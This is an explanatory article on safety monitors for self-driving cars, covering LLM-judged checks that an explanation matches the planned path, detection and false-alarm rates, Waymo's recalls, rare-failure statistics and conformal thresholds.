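Some newer driving models write a short explanation before they plan a path, so a monitor can also check whether the two match. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) makes this comparison. If the explanation says the car will change lanes but the path turns into the kerb, something has gone wrong. The paper tests the idea on Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA that writes about a sentence and then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving.

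The monitor gives the sentence and the path to another AI model, the judge, which scores how well they match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm. The path alone can be misleading on a bend. In one example, the sentence described the car moving left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of where the car had been pointing. The road curved to the right, and the car had moved left within its lane, as described.

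Yu and colleagues therefore used a map to measure the car's distance from the centre of its lane. Without these measurements, the monitor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, found 18 of 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 15 of 74 matching pairs. With them, it found 21 mismatches and wrongly flagged four matching pairs.

A mismatch between a path and its explanation isn't necessarily dangerous, so Yu and colleagues also had people judge the safety of each path. Nine of the 100 were unsafe. The improved monitor flagged seven of them, along with 18 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe paths matched their explanations, so even a perfect check for mismatches would have missed them. The same was true of five of the 15 unsafe paths in a separate set from hazardous scenes. SelfOracle found three of the nine in the first set at best, although Yu and colleagues had adapted it to a new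 simulator and present it only as a simple point of reference.

These results are encouraging, but they cover only explanations that people had already judged reliable. Yu and colleagues started with 150 pairs and excluded 50 because the explanation was unreliable. In 43 of those, the explanation didn't fit the scene. For example, it described a vehicle as ahead when it was in the next lane. Explanations for lane changes were especially poor, with only 16 of 42 reliable.

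The excluded pairs contained eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set. These pairs are also likely to include errors shared by the explanation and the path. If the model misreads the scene, both can follow from that mistake and so match each other. For example, a car that misses a lane closure might explain that it is keeping its lane because the road is clear, and then stay in the lane. The check is better suited to failures in which the model describes the scene correctly but plans the wrong action.

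Speed is another problem, since Alpamayo produces a new plan ten times a second. A typical check took 3.75 seconds with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large open model, as the judge. The fastest judge took about a tenth of a second but flagged 38 of the 91 safe paths. Yu and colleagues ran all the checks on recorded plans, so it is unknown whether acting on the alarms would make the car safer.

### How retraining changes what a monitor can catch

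A monitor's detection rate also depends on which failures the driving model still has. Suppose a fleet has 2,000 failures over some period. Of these, 90% are type A, such as entering a lane closed with a familiar row of cones, and the monitor catches 95% of them. The other 10% are type B, such as entering a lane closed only by an unusual sign, and the monitor catches 20%. The developer then retrains the driving model, which removes nine tenths of the type A failures and leaves type B as it was. The monitor doesn't change:

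| | Failures | Caught | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: type A | 1,800 | 1,710 | 90 | 95% |
| Before: type B | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| **Before: total** | **2,000** | **1,750** | **250** | **87.5%** |
| After: type A | 180 | 171 | 9 | 95% |
| After: type B | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| **After: total** | **380** | **211** | **169** | **55.5%** |

The monitor's detection rate falls from 87.5% to 55.5%, but the car is safer because undetected failures fall from 250 to 169, or from 12.5% to 8.45% of the original number of failures. The monitor is as good as before at detecting each type of failure, but it catches 211 failures instead of 1,750 because most of the failures it could catch no longer happen. A developer who looked only at the detection rate might wrongly think that the monitor had broken.

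The numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect this pattern. Failures with many recordings are the easiest to retrain a driving model on, and a learned monitor usually catches them best because it had many examples too. Type B failures are hard for both the driving model and the monitor.

Because the detection rate fell, a developer who reuses the monitor's old miss rate will underestimate the risk of the new release. Applying the old rate of 12.5% to the new release's 380 failures gives an estimate of about 48 undetected failures. The actual number is 169, about three and a half times as many.

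Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, warn against this shortcut and studied the problem in simulation. They trained a network to drive and saved versions of it at different stages. Each version drove the same set of trips without a monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the trips with a monitor that used lidar to detect obstacles and could trigger emergency braking. They recorded its coverage, which is the share of crashes it prevented:

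coverage = crashes prevented by the monitor / crashes that would happen without it

In the replay, Terrosi and colleagues kept the comparison fair by letting the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before each recorded crash. If it had been able to brake from the start, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never reached the danger. They counted every alarm before those two seconds as false.

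Researchers found that better driving models could make a monitor less effective, even though the monitor had its own lidar, which the driving model didn't use. Separate sensors reduce the risk of a shared blind spot, but the mix of remaining failures can still change as the driving model improves.

Terrosi and colleagues also found that further training can make the driving model safer on its own but the monitored car less safe. This can't happen in the example as long as retraining only removes failures. But suppose retraining also raises type B failures from 200 to 320. Total failures would still fall from 2,000 to 500. The monitor would miss 9 of type A and 256 of type B, or 265 in all, compared with 250 before retraining, so the car would be slightly more dangerous.

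The simulation left out another way that training could do harm. A driving model might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard, which could cause a rear-end collision. In the study, the monitor could brake only when a crash was already coming, so its interventions could only help.

The study shows that these effects can occur but gives little idea of how common they are on real roads. It used a simple simulated car with a top speed of 50 km/h, and its driving models were still early in training. A commercial developer's model has far fewer failures left, and the mix of failures may change less between releases.

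Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the driving model and the monitor as one system, since a good result for either alone doesn't guarantee a safe car. Measuring the monitor separately for each type of failure would also help. In the example, the rates of 95% and 20% stay the same after retraining, so a developer who knew them and the new number of failures of each type could correctly predict the 169 undetected failures. This works only for failure types the developer has already identified and recorded often enough to measure.

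## Whether learning from past failures catches the next one

Retraining and learned monitors both start from failures that have already happened. If the next failure resembles one on record, either approach may prevent it or reduce the harm. Otherwise, the model or monitor must have learned something general enough to apply to the new case. Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 are probably the best public evidence on how often that works. They describe what went wrong and what the company changed, and in two cases similar behaviour returned after the fix.

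### Closed freeway lanes

When Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, one of its engineering directors said that construction and police activity on freeways can differ from what cars encounter on city streets (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

The failures that led to the recall of June 2026 began in Phoenix, where one car drove past ramp closure signs on 11 April and five more did so on 19 April. Seven cars then drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a passenger who rode that month and remembers seeing construction signs, lights and police in the distance as his car sped up.

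After these 13 incursions, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, all capable of driverless freeway driving. It began installing new software on 16 June. The recall report filed with NHTSA dates the first return to freeway driving to 25 June, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts it in July. In August, Waymo expanded its service area in California.

The incursions began again in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's summary of Waymo's next filing, lists eight cars that failed to recognise lanes closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles between 1 October and 6 November. These presumably include three that drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Waymo tightened its limits on freeway driving on 6 November. On 9 November, three more cars entered a construction zone marked with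 cones, and Waymo added further limits over the next two days.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break on 6 November. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

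Waymo filed a new recall of 4,488 cars over closed freeway lanes on 19 November. It was still working on the remedy at the time, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. None of the 11 autumn incursions caused a collision or an injury.

The Phoenix failures were misreadings, and the autumn failures look like misreadings too, though the published accounts don't include the software's confidence level. The May failures could have been misreadings, wrong actions or both.

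It is harder to tell how well the June software worked. Waymo's cars had 13 incursions in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. The count barely fell, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate per mile did without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. Tiền Phong's summary mentions no incursions between late June and 1 October, so the new software may have handled many closures correctly. Even so, the DMV is right that the corrective action after May was not enough to stop the problem from recurring.

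### Floodwater and school buses

The flooded-road recall is a clear case of a wrong action, since the car had detected the water before it drove in. Ferrell (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*, reports that the water swept the empty car into a creek in San Antonio. The recall covered 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to keep them off faster roads that were likely to flood. According to CBS News, it paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Such limits work only if the developer can predict where the water will be, and the pause suggests that Waymo's first limits missed some of those places.

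A software update introduced the failure behind Waymo's December 2025 school bus recall. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on to clear the road. The car had already responded to the bus, so the failure was mainly a wrong action, although a wrong prediction led to it.

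The behaviour first appeared with the new release, so no archive of earlier failures could have contained it. Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating why cars were passing school buses more often. All 3,067 affected cars received corrected software between 5 and 17 November. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer claimed that the updates had made the company's cars better than human drivers in this area.

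The violations continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the Austin school district as saying that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it was in place. Waymo replies in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations cover only violations that someone noticed.

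At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation agency, describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistance agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

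The car was uncertain about the scene, so it waited and asked a human agent, as a cautious design would have it do. The fallback failed because the agent gave the wrong answer. Training the driving model on the previous autumn's failures would not have corrected that answer, although a model that recognised the signals with more certainty might not have needed to ask.

### What a monitor might have flagged

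No published test has run a monitor on these events. The judgements in this table are therefore inferences from the recall reports and news accounts:

| Event | Kind of failure | Learned monitor | Novelty detector | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp closures, April 2026 | Misreading | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, with a list of planned closures |
| Cones, May 2026 | Misreading or wrong action | Unlikely | Possibly | Only if perception reported the closure |
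| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Misreading | Possibly | Possibly | Only with a list of closures or better perception |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Wrong action | Unlikely | Probably | Yes |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Wrong action | Only after the first cases | Unlikely | Yes |
| School bus, January 2026 | Uncertain misreading | Possibly | Unlikely | Only if it overruled the agent |

A learned monitor trained after the Phoenix events would have had six recordings of cars passing ramp signs, while Kuhn used 2,549 disengagements for BMW's monitor. It would probably have learned very little about cones from those six. A monitor trained in October would have had a better chance, because it could have used all 13 incursions, simulated variations of them and takeovers by safety drivers in freeway tests. But Waymo presumably used much of the same material to improve the driving model, which still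 failed, so the monitor might have missed the same closures.

Earlier recordings might even have made a learned monitor less likely to catch the school bus failures, because they would mostly have shown cars waiting safely. Examples of the new behaviour accumulated within weeks, but Waymo's engineers needed only about as long to find the cause and correct the software. A monitor would have had to be ready very quickly to be of much use.

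A novelty detector would probably not have flagged a school bus as unusual. Cones are also common, and a threshold low enough to flag one unusual row of them might flag most roadworks. The flooded road probably did look unusual, but the car had already detected the water, so another alarm would have helped only if it had led to a stronger response than slowing down.

The rule-based checker works best when the car has read the scene correctly. One rule could forbid the car to enter water it has classified as possibly impassable, and another could make it wait until a school bus switches off its lights. Engineers could have written both before the first failure. They would still have had to rank the rules correctly, because Waymo's rule of keeping out of a bus's way was also reasonable but conflicted with a more important one.

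For closed lanes, the checker could compare the planned route with a list of announced closures. This might have stopped the Phoenix cars even though they misread the signs, but it would not help with a lane that the police had closed five minutes earlier. Waymo's existing onboard check of planned paths evidently did not prevent any of these failures, presumably because it did not test for them or lacked the necessary information.

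As an interim remedy for both the freeway failures and the floods, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, even if no one has recorded that kind of closure before. Restrictions also take effect quickly, as they did after the flood, but they reduce the number of trips Waymo can offer. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and told CBS News that the company refused. Narrower restrictions rule out fewer trips but again depend on predicting where the next failure will happen. Three days after Waymo introduced limits on 6 November, three cars entered a closed construction zone.

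### Known and unknown hazards

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards they have identified and hazards they have yet to find. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, as when a camera works as designed but the software can't make out a sign. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

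| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The developer knows that the car may behave dangerously here | The developer has confirmed that the car copes |
| **Unknown** | The car would behave dangerously, but the developer hasn't discovered this | The car would cope, but the developer hasn't checked |

The developer's task is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Discovering an unknown hazardous scenario only moves it into the known group. The car becomes safer once the developer changes the software or keeps the car out of that scenario.

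A learned monitor and a driving model retrained on recorded failures address only known hazards, unless what they learn carries over to other scenarios. A silent failure can remain an unknown hazard even after it happens. Novelty detectors can flag a scene that no developer has considered, but they can't determine whether it is dangerous.

Whether a hazard counts as known depends on how precisely the developer describes it. Construction on freeways was a known concern before Waymo carried its first paying passenger there, but the combination of a gap between cones and traffic that the car was trying to avoid may have been unknown until 18 May. ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering conditions" for the specific conditions that set off dangerous behaviour. In the flood case, Waymo's cars could detect water that might be impassable, so the company had evidently thought about floods, but perhaps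 it had not discovered that a car on a faster road would slow down and continue.

Another recall that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 shows how small a triggering condition can be. Tiền Phong reports that in May a Waymo correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. Once the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. In terms of the four kinds of failure, the car read the signal correctly but took the wrong action when it stopped following the signal once the officer was hidden. A test in which the officer stayed visible throughout would not have revealed the problem.

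### How rare failures come to dominate

The danger that remains unknown depends on how many types of failure there are and how rare each one is. Suppose a driving model has 1,000 common types of failure, each of which occurs once per 10 million miles on average. It also has 10,000 rare types, each of which occurs once per billion miles. If occurrences are random and independent, the chance that a given type has appeared at least once is:

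P(seen) = 1 − e^(−m/M)

If failures of a given type occur independently, on average once every M miles, the chance that a fleet has encountered at least one after driving m miles is 1 − e^(−m/M). After 30 million miles, that chance is about 95% for a common type that occurs once every 10 million miles, and about 3% for a rare type that occurs once every billion miles.

Now assume that the developer permanently fixes each type as soon as it appears, without causing any new failures. This is very optimistic, as the school buses and closed lanes show. The table gives the expected results:

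| Miles driven | Common types not yet seen | Rare types not yet seen | Common failures per million miles | Rare failures per million miles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 30 million | 50 | 9,704 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 14.7 |
| 300 million | 0 | 7,408 | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 3,679 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

At the start, the common types cause ten out of every eleven failures. After 30 million miles, the total failure rate has fallen by 87%, and the rare types cause about two thirds of the remaining failures, which is also most of the remaining risk if all failures are equally harmful. The fleet then has to drive another 270 million miles to halve the remaining failure rate.

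A large fleet can cover the first stage quickly. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites an NHTSA figure of two million miles a week. At that pace, 30 million miles take 15 weeks, but a billion take almost ten years. A larger fleet would find the rare types of failure sooner, but would also have more failures each week until the developer fixed them.

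Engineers may be able to find and fix a fault after one occurrence, but one is rarely enough to train a monitor. In the example, if the failures continue while the developer collects data, each common type occurs three times on average in 30 million miles. Only about 18% of the common types would occur five times or more, and almost certainly none of the rare ones would. For the rare types, a learned monitor would have to rely almost entirely on simulated examples or on what it had learned from other failures.

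A developer can estimate the remaining danger without knowing how many types exist. A method named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once:

failure rate from unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once / miles driven

In the example, about 440 types would have occurred exactly once in 30 million miles. Dividing 440 by 30 gives about 14.7 failures per million miles, the same as the total in the table. The intuition is that if many types have appeared only once, there are probably many similar ones that have not appeared yet. The estimate works only if the driving model stays the same while the developer collects the data, and if the developer records every failure and sorts failures into types consistently.

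Waymo's recalls look a little like a sample from a long list of rare failure types. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* mentions one in 2024 after cars mispredicted the movement of a towed vehicle, another after a car hit a utility pole, and one in 2025 over collisions with chains and gates. Later recalls concerned school buses, floods, closed lanes and the hidden police officer. However, recalls cover only failures that the company or the regulator considers serious. Waymo also began driving in new places and on freeways during this period, so some of these failures may have appeared because the cars were in new conditions, where such failures could be fairly common.

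### Whether a lesson carries over to new types

The calculation treats each type of failure as separate. Defenders of learning from failures would object that a network that has learned to handle cones in 50 arrangements may also handle a 51st. If so, fixing one type of failure can prevent others that have never occurred.

This would make a big difference in the example. Suppose the 10,000 rare types belong to 500 families of 20, such as different ways of closing a lane. Each type still occurs once per billion miles, but some member of a given family occurs once per 50 million miles. After 30 million miles, the fleet has encountered about 45% of the families but only 3% of the individual types. If fixing one member fixes the whole family, the rare failures fall to about 5.5 per million miles instead of 9.7. If each fix works for only half of the family, they fall to about 7.7.

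There is good evidence that driving models generalise to some extent. No fleet has recorded every combination of street, weather and road user that its cars will meet, yet Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The planners that Baniodeh and colleagues studied also improved with more training computation, without anyone fixing individual types of failure. Neither result measures how well a model handles the rarest scenes, because those scenes have little effect on an average.

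The recall over chains and gates may have fixed a whole family of similar failures. KTVU reports 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* quotes the recall report, which describes a problem with chains, gates "and similar roadway barriers". All the affected cars had new software by late December 2024. Later recalls concerned other problems, but a slow collision with a chain could easily happen again without leading to another recall.

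There is less evidence about learned monitors. RiskMonitor's success in simulated emergencies is probably the most encouraging result, but those emergencies all involved other road users, so the test can't show whether RiskMonitor would recognise an empty closed lane as dangerous. The D2MON test included no new kinds of crash. One of Kuhn's monitors did worse on rare types of object, which suggests that what it had learned carried over only partly.

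The closed lanes are the most direct test on real roads, and the result is discouraging. The events in April and May are weak evidence, because Waymo first responded with operational measures and may not have done much retraining. The June software is a fairer test, because Waymo intended it to improve the recognition of freeway construction zones in general. Cars with later software still drove into closed lanes in the autumn. The public record contains only failures, so it doesn't show whether the software learned to handle most closures and failed only at a few unusual ones.

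A developer could measure this before release by leaving one type of failure out of the training data at a time. For example, it could train a monitor on every recorded failure except those involving lanes closed with cones, then test it on those failures and on uneventful trips past similar cones. Comparing the results with those of a monitor trained on all the failures would show how much detection depends on having seen that type before. The same test is possible for a driving model but takes far more computation, because each round requires training a much larger network.

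Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Replaying the 24 known incursions would not be enough, since the June software presumably passed such a test on the first 13. Waymo could provide more convincing evidence by testing its software on types of closure it had kept out of training, and by reporting how many closures its cars handled correctly on freeways with a safety driver on board.

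## How many false alarms a monitor may raise

A monitor that recognised the next closed lane would still be of little use if it also raised an alarm in hundreds of open ones. This problem looks small in most studies because failures are far more common in their test data than on the road. In Kuhn's test, half of the clips ended in a failure. With a detection rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 15%, about 85% of the alarms in such a test are correct.

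### One failure in ten hours

Suppose instead that a car fails once in ten hours. Those ten hours contain 3,600 windows of ten seconds, and only one of them ends in a failure. Applying Kuhn's two rates to these windows, purely as an illustration, gives:

false alarms = 3,599 × 0.15 ≈ 540

correct alarms = 1 × 0.86 = 0.86

Only about 1 alarm in 630 would be correct, and a false alarm would come roughly every 67 seconds. To get one false alarm for each correct alarm without losing any detections, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate by a factor of about 600, from 15% to about 0.024% (0.86/3,599).

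Accuracy can't be used to detect this problem, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 3,599 of the 3,600 windows. Neither can AUROC, because it doesn't depend on how rare failures are. When the numbers of failures and successes differ greatly, Ferreira and colleagues recommend a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

RiskMonitor-G's precision depended on the test data. Xiong and colleagues measured it at a threshold where the monitor caught half of all collisions. In simulated emergencies, where about half of the samples were collisions, 95.0% of its alarms were correct. On ordinary recorded drives, 46.5% to 63.1% were correct, depending on the planner. Collisions were rarer in those drives, but the scenes also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole drop.

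If the monitor stays the same, a better driving model increases the number of false alarms per failure. If retraining reduces failures to one per hundred hours, there are 5,400 false alarms per failure, and about 1 alarm in 6,300 is correct. The driver is interrupted as often as before, but there are only a tenth as many failures to catch, and the monitor may catch a smaller share of them, as in the earlier example of retraining.

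### Counting alarms instead of windows

The figure of 540 treats each window as a separate alarm, but Kuhn's monitor makes ten predictions a second and smooths them over three seconds. His false alarm rate is a share of these predictions. Over ten hours, a rate of 15% amounts to an hour and a half of false alarms, which could be 1,800 alarms of three seconds each or 18 of five minutes each. Long alarms are plausible if the monitor has mostly learned to recognise difficult places, because a car can spend minutes in a busy district.

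Smoothing can remove many short alarms. *LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor on 30 minutes of normal simulated driving and found false alarms in 8.29% of frames, or about two and a half minutes in total. Adding a filter with hysteresis reduced this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds. Hysteresis typically means that an alarm needs a higher score to start than to continue. Such filters can also delay correct alarms, but this test couldn't measure the delay because the driving included no failures.

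The same monitor can have different false alarm rates depending on the unit used. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) divides each window of driving into short intervals. At one setting, the monitor detected 57.1% of disengagements, and its false alarm rate was 5.3% per interval but 10.0% per window, because a false alarm in any interval makes the whole window count as one. According to the study, neither figure is a rate per driving hour.

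False alarm rates per hour or per mile would be far more useful, but researchers seldom report them. One reason may be that measuring low rates takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises less than one false alarm an hour, a developer needs about three hours of driving without any. The target in the example, 0.86 false alarms in ten hours, would require about 35 hours without any.

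Common test settings allow far more false alarms than that target. *EvoEye* (2026), which monitors Baidu's Apollo software, sets its thresholds for false alarm rates of 1% and 5%. If those rates applied to ten-second windows, they would mean 36 and 180 false alarms in ten hours.

Some false alarms come from the data used to train monitors. *BADAS* (2025) criticises common crash-video datasets for including accidents that don't involve the car with the camera. A monitor trained on them may react to a crash two lanes away as if its own car were in danger. Training only on crashes that involve the car with the camera should reduce these false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive to real threats.

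A monitor can also learn from its own false alarms. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella collected scenes that a novelty detector had flagged but the driving model had handled well, and used them to retrain the detector. In a simulator, this greatly reduced false alarms and preserved the detector's ability to predict failures. The method depends on judging correctly whether the car drove well, because the detector learns to treat any missed failure as normal.

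### When an alarm is worth acting on

One correct alarm in 630 isn't necessarily too few. If slowing down costs a few seconds and a missed failure could kill someone, hundreds of unnecessary slowdowns may be a reasonable price. Let p be the probability of a failure, C_false the cost of an unnecessary fallback and C_miss the cost of a failure that the car does nothing about. If the fallback always prevents the failure and costs nothing when it is needed, the expected costs are:

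cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_false

cost of not acting = p × C_miss

Acting is cheaper when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed failure is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should act whenever the failure probability p exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In the example, the average probability of failure when the alarm is raised is 0.16%, so acting on the alarms would be worthwhile on average.

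But no fallback always works. Let e be the share of failures that it prevents. Acting on a real failure then still costs (1 − e) × C_miss on average, and the threshold becomes:

p > C_false / (C_false + e × C_miss)

With the same costs, a fallback that prevents half of the failures is worth using only when the probability of failure is above 0.2%, and for one that prevents a tenth, the threshold is about 1%. The average alarm in the example no longer reaches either threshold.

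*RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors that stop and reset an object-handling robot when they predict a failure. One monitor detected 87.9% of failures, but often so late that the robot had already wasted much of its time. Given the losses from resets, using the monitor would do more good than harm only if its false alarm rate stayed below 1.01%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so acting on its alarms was worse than never intervening. Crashes do far more harm than failed robot tasks, so the break-even rate for a car could be much higher, but a developer has to calculate it for each fallback.

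### The cost of each fallback

The table applies the formula to four fallbacks. A missed failure costs 1,000 units, and all the numbers are invented:

| Fallback | Cost of a false alarm | Failures prevented | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the driver | 1 | 30% | 0.33% |
| Request for remote help | 5 | 20% | 2.4% |
| Slowing down | 2 | 50% | 0.40% |
| Stop in a live lane | 50 | 80% | 5.9% |

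A car could therefore slow down at a fairly low probability and stop only at a much higher one. A single alarm threshold for both would make it stop too often or slow down too rarely.

The value of a warning depends on the driver. Kuhn's monitor gives at most seven seconds of notice, but drivers who have been looking away can take several times as long to regain control, so a warning alone would prevent few failures for them. An attentive driver can react much faster but may already have noticed the danger. At a stricter setting, the monitor in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* flagged 33.1% of disengagements, with a false alarm rate of 2.3% per window. Only 19.8% of disengagements had an alarm at least one second beforehand.

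False warnings also make later warnings less effective, because drivers can learn to ignore the alarm. This is a greater danger than the discomfort Stocco and Tonella mention. The first false warning of the day may do almost no harm, but the fiftieth may lead the driver to ignore a correct one. The formula doesn't include this effect because it treats each alarm separately.

A driverless car can ask a remote agent instead. This works best when the car can wait safely for an answer. If each car raised 54 false alarms an hour and each alarm took ten seconds of the agent's time, one agent could handle only six or seven cars. The agent can also be wrong, as with the school bus in Austin.

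Slowing down gives the car more time to see and respond, but braking too hard could cause the car behind to hit it. At 20 m/s, the safe following distance in the earlier example was 56.5 metres. A driver who keeps a two-second gap is only 40 metres behind and could hit a car that brakes as hard as it can. If the car in front slows at 2 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks by only about six metres before both cars are going at the same speed. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025) lists sudden braking among the new risks that a false alarm can create.

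A car that brakes to a stop in a live lane remains a hazard. Under the same assumptions, a driver who comes round a bend at 20 m/s needs 81.5 metres to avoid hitting it. At freeway speeds, the distance is much longer. Pulling onto the shoulder would be safer, but the car must perceive the shoulder correctly and steer to it, perhaps with the same software that triggered the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues note that it is hard to design a simple backup controller that doesn't rely on machine learning to understand the scene. They also find that most studies of monitors don't investigate what the system should do after an alarm, so there is little evidence for choosing realistic values for the table.

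### Turning scores into probabilities

The formula takes the probability of a failure as input, but most monitors produce only a score. A monitor is well calibrated if its scores match how often failures follow. For example, a failure should follow about 2% of the windows that score 0.02.

A monitor trained on equal numbers of failures and successes can't meet this standard on the road without a correction, even if its scores are accurate for the training mix. The developer has to adjust for how rare failures really are:

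real odds of failure = s / (1 − s) × (number of failures / number of uneventful windows)

Here s is the monitor's score. With one failure for every 3,599 uneventful windows, the results are:

| Score on balanced data | Failure probability on the road |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03% |
| 0.90 | 0.25% |
| 0.99 | 2.7% |

Kuhn's usual alarm threshold of 0.5 would therefore be much too low for any of the fallbacks in the previous table. Slowing down would require a score of about 0.935, and stopping in a live lane about 0.996. These scores are also the hardest to check, because if the probability is 0.4%, a developer can expect only four failures in 1,000 such windows, and chance could easily double or halve that number.

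Large general-purpose models also have this problem. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models by giving them a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and asking whether the path was safe. Used directly, the models flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the paths that led to a collision in simulation. With a rule that should catch about 90% of those paths when a model's scores are well calibrated, they caught 20.1% and 78.1%.

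### Limiting the share of missed failures

Conformal prediction can limit the share of failures a monitor misses, even if the monitor's probabilities are inaccurate. The developer runs the monitor on recorded failures that weren't in its training data and uses the resulting scores to set the alarm threshold.

Suppose there are 19 such failures, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score is at least as high as the lowest of the 19. It will miss the next failure only if that failure scores lower than all of them. If the 20 failures are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new one has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lowest. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 5%, however good or bad the monitor is.

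A limit of ε on the miss rate requires at least 1/ε − 1 recorded failures, or 99 for a limit of 1%. With only that many, a single unusually low score sets the threshold and may cause many false alarms. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, find that about 30 examples are enough for a 5% limit in practice. The standard statistical bound they compare this with would require about 600 for 95% confidence. This comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because 59 failures in a row without a miss would also show a miss rate below 5% with that confidence.

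The conformal guarantee needs fewer examples partly because it is weaker. It limits the chance of missing any one failure but allows misses to occur together. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for an individual driver, who will rarely have more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. If a monitor can't recognise a certain type of lane closure, the monitors in many cars could miss it on the same morning. Misses weren't strongly correlated in the two real-world driving datasets that Luo and colleagues tested, though their monitor only had to predict when another vehicle would come too close.

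The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. For a broad class of warning rules, Luo and colleagues prove that:

false alarm rate ≥ 1 − (T + 1) × ε

T is the number of recorded failures. With only the six ramp closures from Phoenix (T = 6) and a 5% limit on misses, the false alarm rate would have to be at least 65%. With 19 or more failures, this lower bound disappears, but a poor monitor will still raise many false alarms.

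Marques and colleagues applied a conformal method to their two models, with a limit of 10% on missed collisions. The monitors then caught 89.6% and 88.4% of the dangerous paths, close to the 90% target, but their false alarm rates rose to 51.8% and 44.5%. About 16% of the test frames were dangerous, so only about a quarter of the alarms were correct. On the road, such a monitor would be sounding an alarm roughly half the time.

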